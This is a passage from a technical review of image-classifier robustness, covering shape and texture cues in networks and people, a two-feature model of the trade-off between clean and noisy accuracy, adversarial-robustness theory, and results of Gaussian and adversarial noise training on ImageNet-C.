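The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues infer that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. People were also most affected by the loss of local shape, though far less than ResNet-50 was, and CLIP ViT came closest to them in all but one of the four conditions. ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, did about as well as the plain ViT, so the results do not divide by architecture.

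The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in training recipe. The modern recipe raised the share kept under local shuffling from 28% to 62%. EfficientNet, however, kept only 24% despite modern training.

### How far the suppression results go

Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, judged by local variation in brightness and by high-frequency energy, so "without texture" is too strong a description of the filtered pictures. The 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, judged by the similarity of edges. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% must come from the shuffle removing a larger share of the shape than the filter removed of the texture, but the experiment cannot show how much.

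Shuffling also adds a sharp edge at every tile border, and these edges belong to no object. The measurements do not capture this, because they cap the texture score of an altered picture at the score of the original. Errors caused by the false edges would look like errors caused by the loss of the true ones, and Burgert and colleagues list such artefacts among their limitations.

The scoring rule was also slightly stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers instead took the most probable answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 84% of its accuracy with suppressed texture and 36% with disrupted local shape. The order of the cues stayed the same, but ConvNeXt V2 rose from 65% to 75% with disrupted local shape, which nearly closed the gap between people and the best convolutional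 networks.

Using only sixteen broad categories may also make texture look less important than it is, since a dog's coat is rarely needed to tell it from a car but often needed to tell two breeds apart. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy with suppressed texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Those that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, whose appearance is mostly surface pattern.

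Burgert and colleagues list other limitations. Shape, texture and colour overlap, so no alteration completely removes one and spares the rest. Training may have exposed some pretrained networks to similar alterations, for example through Cutout, which blanks out random squares and so breaks up the object, as shuffling does. This could explain some of the advantage of modern recipes. The human tests used brief views and 16 fixed answers, so they do not capture everything human vision can do.

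Despite its title, the study agrees with Baker and colleagues that a network can classify objects without their whole outline. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle destroyed the overall arrangement. People kept 97%, so they did not need the whole outline for these photographs either. Baker's scrambled silhouettes were much harder for people because the images had no eyes, fur or wheels to go by.

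### Reliance differs by field

The preference for local shape turned out to be specific to everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical and five remote-sensing collections, the latter consisting of detailed pictures of the ground from above. To compare collections with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

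$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With ten categories, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections. This makes sense for stained tissue, blood cells and skin, where colour helps with diagnosis. The chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Suppressing texture caused a moderate drop in accuracy on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on skin and retina images.

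Texture mattered most in remote sensing. Suppressing it lowered accuracy considerably on all five datasets, and removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably. A field or a housing estate has no typical outline and is recognisable by its surface pattern.

Some of the medical results come from weak classifiers. On unaltered images, average per-category accuracy was 44% for the retina network and 54% for the skin network, so both had little accuracy above chance to lose. In addition, the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while those for the other two fields were trained from scratch. Still, the general pattern matches what the images contain, and it is a reason not to treat shape bias as a goal in itself. A training method that makes a network ignore surface patterns would remove a land-cover classifier's main cue.

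### Measuring each cue separately

Two works from 2026 reopened the dispute from opposite sides. Kim and colleagues accept the aim of the cue-conflict test but argue that its images and score are unreliable. They compared networks' results on the stylized images with those on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Success on the shape cue correlated mainly with success on edge drawings and only weakly with success on silhouettes, so the test is a poor measure of how much networks use global shape.

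They also asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. Agreement among them was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, that partly explains why people in 2019 almost always chose shape.

Another weakness of the score is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often the network recognises anything. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, even if it hasn't become better at using shape.

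*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on pictures of computer-drawn objects whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks identified the shape in 35% of pictures and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of about 56%, a slight preference for shape. People told to name the shape were right 87% of the time. The tasks differed, since the experimenters told people which cue to name but read off the networks' probabilities without any such instruction. But by these figures the networks identified either cue in only 62% of pictures, so their preference between cues doesn't fully explain their lower score on shape.

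The set of permitted answers also changes the result. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records a correct "cat". For convolutional networks on the standard cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues report average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all 1,000 ImageNet labels allowed, which gives a shape bias of 16%. With the short list, the averages for the same networks and images are 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

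Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of these, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. It scores each cue separately, by how high the correct label ranks among all the network's answers. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks labelled 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images correctly, which confirms that they can use both cues. Because the two halves show different objects, the 17-point difference does not by itself prove a preference for texture.

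### Is texture bias built into convolution?

Kayyam (2026) defends the older view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. He argues that convolutional networks remain fundamentally biased towards texture, and that more data or augmentation will not change this. Each unit responds to a small neighbourhood, which favours local statistics. Pooling then merges neighbouring values so that small shifts of an object do not matter, but this discards the exact positions that define a whole shape.

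He accepts the objection that cue-conflict images put texture in the background, but he also objects that the alterations used by Burgert and colleagues leave part of each cue in place. His own test uses artificial images, 28 pixels wide, on a neutral background. In training, squares always have stripes and circles always have dots, so either cue is enough to classify an image. He then tests the networks on images with the reverse pairing or with only one of the two cues.

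All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when texture and shape agreed. When the two conflicted, predictions mostly followed texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam sees no contradiction with the suppression results, since a network can lose accuracy when shape is suppressed and still follow texture when the two conflict. This explanation is sensible because the experiments measure different things.

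His stronger claim, that convolution causes the texture bias, does not follow from this test. When he tested a vision transformer and a plain network without convolution, both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The bias in these pictures must have some other source, perhaps that stripes and dots are easier to learn than the difference between a small square and a small circle. A convolutional network modified to keep fewer of its units active relied more on shape, but this improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two other simple datasets, handwritten digits and clothing.

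The training results also count against the claim. Without any change in architecture, training on Stylized ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was removed. Kayyam replies that such training changes the network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. That may be true, but neither his small experiment nor the others test it. His case is stronger for global shape, because better training has not yet produced a convolutional network that clearly matches people there.

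### When only the outline is left

The largest recent comparison on global shape, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, appeared in the journal iScience in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 networks that differed widely in design and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a patch of surface, such as fur, without a recognisable contour. In a further version, many small copies of objects filled the picture, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

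The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and none of the 200 reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Because the networks differed so much in design, convolution alone cannot explain the weakness. The results therefore support Kayyam's description of the gap but count against his explanation of it.

*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise objects such as bananas and shovels from highly fragmented black-and-white drawings. The task requires joining separate pieces of edge into a contour. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, people remained highly accurate even with very fragmented edges, while most of the networks performed near chance.

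These findings are compatible with the LAION-C results, where the best models matched or beat people. The LAION-C distortions leave some colour, background or pieces of surface for a model to use. A silhouette removes all of these, so the model has to use shape, the cue that people handle best.

The comparisons also have different standards of success. On LAION-C, a model matches people if it is as accurate as they are. In the iScience study, a model reproduces the human pattern only if it does well and badly in the same conditions as people. A model that beats people on isolated patches of fur would not reproduce that pattern, nor would one that fails on silhouettes.

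The practical effect of noise and texture shifts depends on which cues remain. Moderate grain hides fine surface detail but leaves colours, coarse textures and most parts of an object visible, so a classifier may still recognise the object without using its whole outline. A backlit animal or a distant vehicle in haze is closer to a silhouette, so good accuracy on grainy images gives little assurance that a classifier will recognise it.

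## Theoretical accounts of the accuracy trade-off

A cue that separates two classes almost perfectly in clean images can become nearly useless when noise covers it. A classifier that relies on the cue makes many errors on noisy images, but one that ignores it is less accurate on clean images. A model with two features is enough to calculate the size of this trade-off and determine when a classifier can avoid it.

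### A model with two features

Suppose the label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two features that are independent and normally distributed given the label. The low-frequency feature has mean *y* and standard deviation 1, and the high-frequency feature has mean 0.2*y* and standard deviation 0.1. The high-frequency feature is weaker but more informative, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one.

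A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>H</sub>, adds the results, and answers with the sign of the total. If the features have variances *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>H</sub>, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_L+0.2\,w_H}{\sqrt{w_L^2v_L+w_H^2v_H}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The numerator is the average score for label 1, and the denominator is the score's standard deviation.

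For normal distributions like these, the best rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula. On clean data, the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. The average score is 1 + 4 = 5 and its standard deviation is √(1 + 400 × 0.01) = 2.24, so the accuracy is Φ(5/2.24) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%.

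Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features raises their variances to 1.25 and 0.26. With the same weights, the score still averages 5, but its standard deviation grows to √(1.25 + 400 × 0.26) = 10.26. Accuracy falls to Φ(0.487), or 68.7%. Almost all of the drop comes from the high-frequency feature, because the classifier multiplies that feature's noise by 20.

The best weights for noisy data are 1/1.25 = 0.80 and 0.2/0.26 = 0.77. They give an average score of 0.954 with a standard deviation of 0.977, so accuracy on noisy data rises by 14.9 points to Φ(0.977), or 83.6%. On clean data the standard deviation is 0.804, and accuracy falls by 10.5 points to Φ(1.187), or 88.2%.

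| Weights (low, high) | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data: (1, 20) | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Best for noisy data: (0.80, 0.77) | 88.2% | 83.6% |
| Best average of the two: about (1, 2.5) | 92.7% | 81.2% |
| Switching between the first two | 98.7% | 83.6% |

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the amount of noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best weights for noisy data are about (0.99, 10), and they still give 98.3% accuracy on clean data. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real networks. Weak training noise kept the error measure on clean CIFAR-10 images low, while strong noise began to raise it.

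### Switching weights to suit the noise

The last row of the table is for a classifier that detects how noisy its input is. It uses the weights (1, 20) on clean data and (0.80, 0.77) on noisy data, so it loses no accuracy on either. If half the inputs are noisy, its average accuracy is 91.1%, compared with at most 87.0% for any fixed pair of weights.

The noise level is hard to estimate from two numbers, but a photograph contains thousands. Suppose a photograph has 100 fine components that carry no information about the label and have a natural standard deviation of 0.1. The average of their squares is about 0.01 in a clean image and 0.26 in a noisy one. This average typically varies by only 14% from image to image, so a classifier would almost never confuse clean and noisy images.

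About 15 points of the 30-point drop from 98.7% to 68.7% are therefore unavoidable, because no classifier can exceed 83.6% on data this noisy. The other 15 points come from using the wrong weights. A classifier can recover them without losing accuracy on clean data if it can represent both rules and infer which one applies. A linear classifier can't do this, but a deep network can in principle. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, AutoAugment improved accuracy on both clean and noisy images, so real networks can avoid at least part of the trade-off.

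The model assumes that the classifier knows the exact distribution of the features, whereas a real network has to learn it from examples. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15. It labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images, so much of its error came from poor generalisation. To switch, a real network also has to recognise the type of noise, which may be why training on one type so often fails to help with another.

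The two features are also independent, whereas *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes fragile features that are entangled with robust ones, such as small patterns that occur as parts of larger, recognisable patterns. A network can't rely less on such a fragile feature without also affecting the robust one.

### Training noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how noisy training data changes what a network learns. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty to the training error that grows with the steepness of the function. Take a network with one input *x*, output *f*(*x*) and target *t*, and add noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small,

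$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi f'(x)+\tfrac12\xi^2f''(x)$$

Subtracting the target, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

$$(f(x)-t)^2+\sigma^2f'(x)^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-t)\,f''(x)$$

The last term can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty, but Bishop shows that it vanishes at the minimum. With enough data, a flexible network's output for each input is close to the average target for that input, so *f*(*x*) − *t* averages to almost zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus σ² times the squared slope. For an image, the penalty adds up the squared slopes with respect to each pixel value.

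In the two-feature model, this result is exact for any amount of noise, because a linear function has no second derivative. The clean weights, scaled to minimise the squared error, become (0.17, 3.33) and give an error of 0.17 on clean data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25 × (0.17² + 3.33²), or about 2.8, nearly all of it from the high-frequency feature. The weights for noisy data become (0.41, 0.39), which raises the clean error to 0.43 but lowers the penalty to 0.08. Fine detail is faint in photographs, so a network needs a steep response to use it, and the penalty discourages steep responses.

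Bishop also covers cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers minimise. For cross-entropy, the penalty divides the squared slope of the output probability *f* by *f*(1 − *f*). With a standard logistic output unit, which turns a raw score into a probability, this is the same as multiplying the squared slope of the raw score by *f*(1 − *f*). That factor is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *f* is 0.99, so small noise flattens the network's response mainly where it is undecided.

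The derivation requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale is not small, and a network that memorises a limited set of images violates the assumption of plentiful data. For larger noise, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) give a more useful description in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. The network learns a blurred version of the target function, in which each value is an average over nearby inputs. They add that the network needs to see many more examples to average out the noise.

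Bishop also assumes that the noise has mean zero and is independent across input values. Fog has neither property, so the smoothness penalty gives no reason to expect noise training to help with fog.

### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of images at which a classifier's answer changes. Ford and colleagues use its distance to link random noise to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance *d* from a correctly labelled image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs when it exceeds *d*. Therefore

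$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{error})$$

One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 implies that the decision boundary is 0.233 from the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noise vector at this σ has a length of about 38.8, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary.

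To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% error for each test image and then searched for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance was close to the prediction. For the panda described earlier, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The search can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

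The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without any assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.233 of an error. Increasing that median distance to 0.5 would require an error rate of at most Φ(−5), about three in ten million. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, not from the original image.

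The decision boundaries of real networks are not flat. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of networks trained on CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest direction at a right angle to the first, and so on. The boundary stayed close for up to 50 such directions, and its distance grew only slowly. If there were a single flat boundary, every direction at a right angle to the first would run parallel to it and never reach it.

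The formula can still give roughly the right distance. If 50 flat boundaries were at right angles to one another and equally far away, each would need to cause about 0.02% error for a total of 1%. At σ = 0.1, they would be 0.354 away, compared with 0.233 for a single boundary, which is still tiny relative to the length of the noise.

Paiton and colleagues also found that, at every point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. These two kinds of curvature have opposite effects on the error rate. The effects partly cancel, which may help explain why the flat approximation works. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them further from the images. Training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

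Ford and colleagues report one clear exception to the flat-boundary account. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than a normally trained one but did no better under random noise.

The formula also assumes exactly Gaussian noise, and small departures can matter a lot. When Ford and colleagues added noise directly to ImageNet images, noise augmentation raised the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the JPEG files distributed with ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. Compression removed most of the benefit, although people can barely see its effect on the images.

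### Predictive but fragile features

The distance formula predicts that robustness to noise and to adversarial perturbations will often improve together, but it does not predict whether improving either will reduce clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness to adversarial perturbations can require a loss of clean accuracy.

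"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" gives an example in which one strong feature matches the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, which are independent given the label. Each has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches 99.9% of the time.

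An adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can move the means of all the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, exactly where they would be for the other class. Now consider any classifier with 99% clean accuracy:

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it mislabels at most a fifth of these.
2. When the strong feature is right and the adversary has reversed the weak ones, the input looks just like a clean input from the other class with a wrong strong feature.
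3. The classifier therefore chooses the other class at least four times in five. It is right on at most 20% of these inputs, which make up 95% of the total, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

Any errors it makes on clean inputs with a correct strong feature lower this limit further. More training data does not help, because the adversary makes the two cases identical. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

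In this example, random noise of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on every feature, leaves accuracy at 99.9% because it averages out over 10,000 features. Even a standard deviation of 1 only lowers accuracy to 98.3%. Noise does far more harm in the two-feature model because it is five times the natural spread of the high-frequency feature. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar difference for a simple linear prediction problem. As the number of features grows, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears for random changes but remains for adversarial ones. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues therefore does not explain why networks fail under camera noise.

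Ilyas and colleagues looked for fragile features in real photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a small adversarial perturbation towards another class and relabelled it as that class. A person might see an ordinary dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

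The new network scored 63.3% when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every image of one class received the same new label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence because any leftover visible content would have lowered the score. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in medical images too.

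The experiment doesn't prove that every adversarial perturbation works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit one network's blind spots instead of predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

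Fragile features are not necessarily fine detail. Ilyas and colleagues' definition does not mention frequency, and the Fourier tests found that perturbations against normally trained networks are spread across the whole spectrum. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), however, describes fragile features as faint, high-frequency patterns and builds artificial data on that basis.

Robustness and accuracy do not always conflict, even when fragile features exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier is possible, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when training data was scarce, and that this benefit disappeared as the amount of data grew.

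One proposal for avoiding the trade-off is to use only features that cause the label. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, correlations that hold in the training data but break under new conditions. This approach makes sense for a background that happens to accompany an object, but it doesn't help with sensor noise, which can hide genuine properties of the object. In the two-feature model, dropping the high-frequency feature lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%, even though the feature isn't spurious.

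### How many parameters robustness requires

A classifier needs enough parameters to fit its training data and still keep the boundary far from the images. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, derive a limit for this. For *n* training examples with *d* values each and a classifier with *p* parameters, the average distance to the boundary can be at most roughly proportional to

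$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

if the classifier fits the training data more closely than any classifier in its family can fit new data. Four times as many parameters double the limit. To keep the distance from shrinking as *n* and *d* grow, *p* must be of the order of *nd*. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with 3,072 values each, *nd* is about 154 million, although unknown constants make this a scaling rule and not a target.

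The proof assumes that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average, which is true for normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere but unproven for photographs. If photographs effectively vary in far fewer than *d* ways, that smaller number replaces *d*. The result also only limits how robust a network of a given size can be, so a large network can still be fragile.

In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks did have more distant boundaries, but the fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 reached only about 50% test accuracy, so they are a poor guide to modern classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues also point out that extra parameters can't remove the trade-off completely. Even the best possible classifier has a finite average distance to its boundary, and pushing the boundary further away than that must reduce accuracy.

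### What networks learn first

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) found that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. In the main experiment, a six-layer network was trained to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles over the input range. It learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, at least for shallow networks with very many parameters.

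One might conclude that networks prefer the low frequencies of images and should tolerate fine noise. But as in the formula for the Lipschitz constant, these are frequencies of the network's output as its input changes, not spatial frequencies in a picture. Two simple functions make the difference clear:

- The strength of a fine checkerboard pattern in an image depends only on the highest image frequency. As a function of the pixels it is linear, so it rises steadily without any oscillation.
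- The sine of 1,000 times the average brightness depends only on the lowest image frequency. As a function of the pixels it oscillates rapidly.

Spectral bias favours the first function, even though that function uses only fine detail. Rahaman and colleagues' test on handwritten digits also concerned the function's frequency, because they added waves to the target values and left the images unchanged.

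Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured spectral bias in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the images of each class. They also found that the bias is sensitive to the strong low frequencies in natural images, so the frequencies of the learned function and those of the images are related in practice, though they are different quantities.

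Networks often learn coarse image content first, but signal strength can explain this without spectral bias. In the two-feature model, a linear classifier starts with both weights at zero and reduces its squared error in small steps. The first step changes each weight in proportion to its feature's mean, so the classifier relies mostly on the low-frequency feature, with low- and high-frequency weights in the ratio 1 to 0.2. At that point accuracy is 85.1% on clean data and 82.3% on noisy data. If training continues until the error stops falling, the classifier relies mostly on the high-frequency feature, with a ratio of 1 to 20, and accuracy rises to 98.7% on clean data but falls to 68.7% on noisy data.

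## Training on noisy and otherwise altered images

Noise augmentation makes a network rely less on the cues that noise hides, but how much this helps depends heavily on the details. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found settings that raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points at almost no cost in clean accuracy. Their procedure is as follows:

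1. Take a network that has already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs.
2. Leave half of the images in each training batch (a group of 70 that the network processes together) unaltered.
3. Add an independent Gaussian random number with σ = 0.5 to every pixel value in the other half, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce its average error on the batch.
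5. Repeat until accuracy stops improving, then continue with adjustments a tenth as large.

Training took 30 to 90 passes through the data. The noise is stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has σ = 0.38. In a mid-grey area, it pushes almost a third of the pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, and clipping sets them to the nearer limit.

### Noise strength, clean images and starting point

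Rusak and colleagues compared several values of σ, and accuracy on ImageNet-C was highest near 0.5. They also trained a network with σ drawn at random for each image from the five values that ImageNet-C uses, 0.08 to 0.38. This network did better than one trained with a fixed σ on the benchmark's Gaussian noise (67% against 58%), because it had trained on exactly that noise, but worse on the 12 corruptions other than noise (45.2% against 47.1%). They chose σ using the same benchmark on which they report results. Because they compared only a few values, this can have inflated the scores only slightly, but the best σ may well differ for other corruptions.

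The unaltered half of each batch preserves accuracy on clean images. A network that ignores fine detail altogether makes more errors on these images, while one that adjusts its weights to suit the noise does well on both halves. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, instead added noise to every image, with σ drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. Clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.6% on ImageNet and from 96.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10. With half-clean batches, the loss on ImageNet was 0.2 points. The two recipes differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean images.

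Rusak and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a trained ResNet-50 on noisy images gave better results than training the network on them from random initial parameters for 120 passes through the data.

### Why earlier trials found less transfer

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of noise performed close to chance on another. Rusak and colleagues point out that the noise in those trials was far stronger than in their own, where they found clear transfer between types of noise. They trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which is not among the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 49% on impulse noise.

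The other discouraging result came from Ford and colleagues, whose noise training improved Inception v3 only slightly on the compressed ImageNet-C files. Rusak and colleagues repeated the trial with the same architecture and the same files:

| Inception v3 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, ordinary training | 75.9% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 52.4% |
| Ford, noise training | 74.2% | 42.7% | 40.3% | 52.3% |
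| Rusak, ordinary training | 77.2% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Rusak, noise training | 78.1% | 49.5% | 60.8% | 43.3% |

The gain on Gaussian noise was 18.8 points instead of 3.7, so file compression does not necessarily cancel the benefit of noise training. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch, added noise to every image and drew σ uniformly between 0 and 0.4, which makes the noise half as strong on average as a fixed σ of 0.4. The later trial changed all three settings at once, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered most. Ford's network performs better in fog, but it already did before any noise training.

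### Results for ResNet-50

Rusak and colleagues compared most of the training methods of the time on one architecture. Gaussian noise is also part of the benchmark, so the last column leaves out the three noise corruptions.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
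| Ordinary and stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated pixels, and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy across the 15 corruptions by 10.2 points. Accuracy rose by about 31 points on each of the three noise corruptions and by an average of 4.8 points on the other 12. The three noise corruptions, which closely resemble the training noise, account for about 6.3 points of the overall gain, or roughly three fifths.

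The remaining gain is still substantial but uneven. Accuracy rose by 11 points on frosted-glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur. It stayed the same on altered brightness and low contrast and fell by 2 on fog. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but with much larger losses.

### Adversarial noise training

Gaussian noise is an arbitrary choice, and some other distribution might confuse a network more. Rusak and colleagues let a second, very small network search for it. This noise generator receives Gaussian random numbers and converts them, pixel by pixel, into noise with a different distribution. It processes each pixel separately, so it can learn to produce mostly small values with a few extreme ones, for instance, but it cannot draw a pattern across the image. Training alternates between the two networks:

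1. The generator starts out producing Gaussian noise. The procedure scales each noise sample to a fixed length of 135, adds it to an image and clips the result.
2. An algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to increase the classifier's error.
3. The classifier then trains on batches in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from saved earlier versions.
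4. After every third of a pass through the data, a new generator replaces the old one and learns from scratch to confuse the classifier as it now is.

The saved versions keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already mastered. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%.

Ordinary adversarial training computes a specific change for each image, whereas this method learns only a distribution from which noise is drawn at random. The learned noise was still much more harmful than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise had to reach a length of 39.0 before the ordinary network misclassified a typical photograph, while the learned noise had to reach only about 16.

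A second version of the generator also uses neighbouring pixels within a 3-by-3 square, so it can produce small clumps that resemble snowflakes. Accuracy on snow was 33% with ordinary training, 36% with the generator that treats pixels independently, and 39% with the second version. Overall accuracy with the second version was 50.4%, with no loss on clean images.

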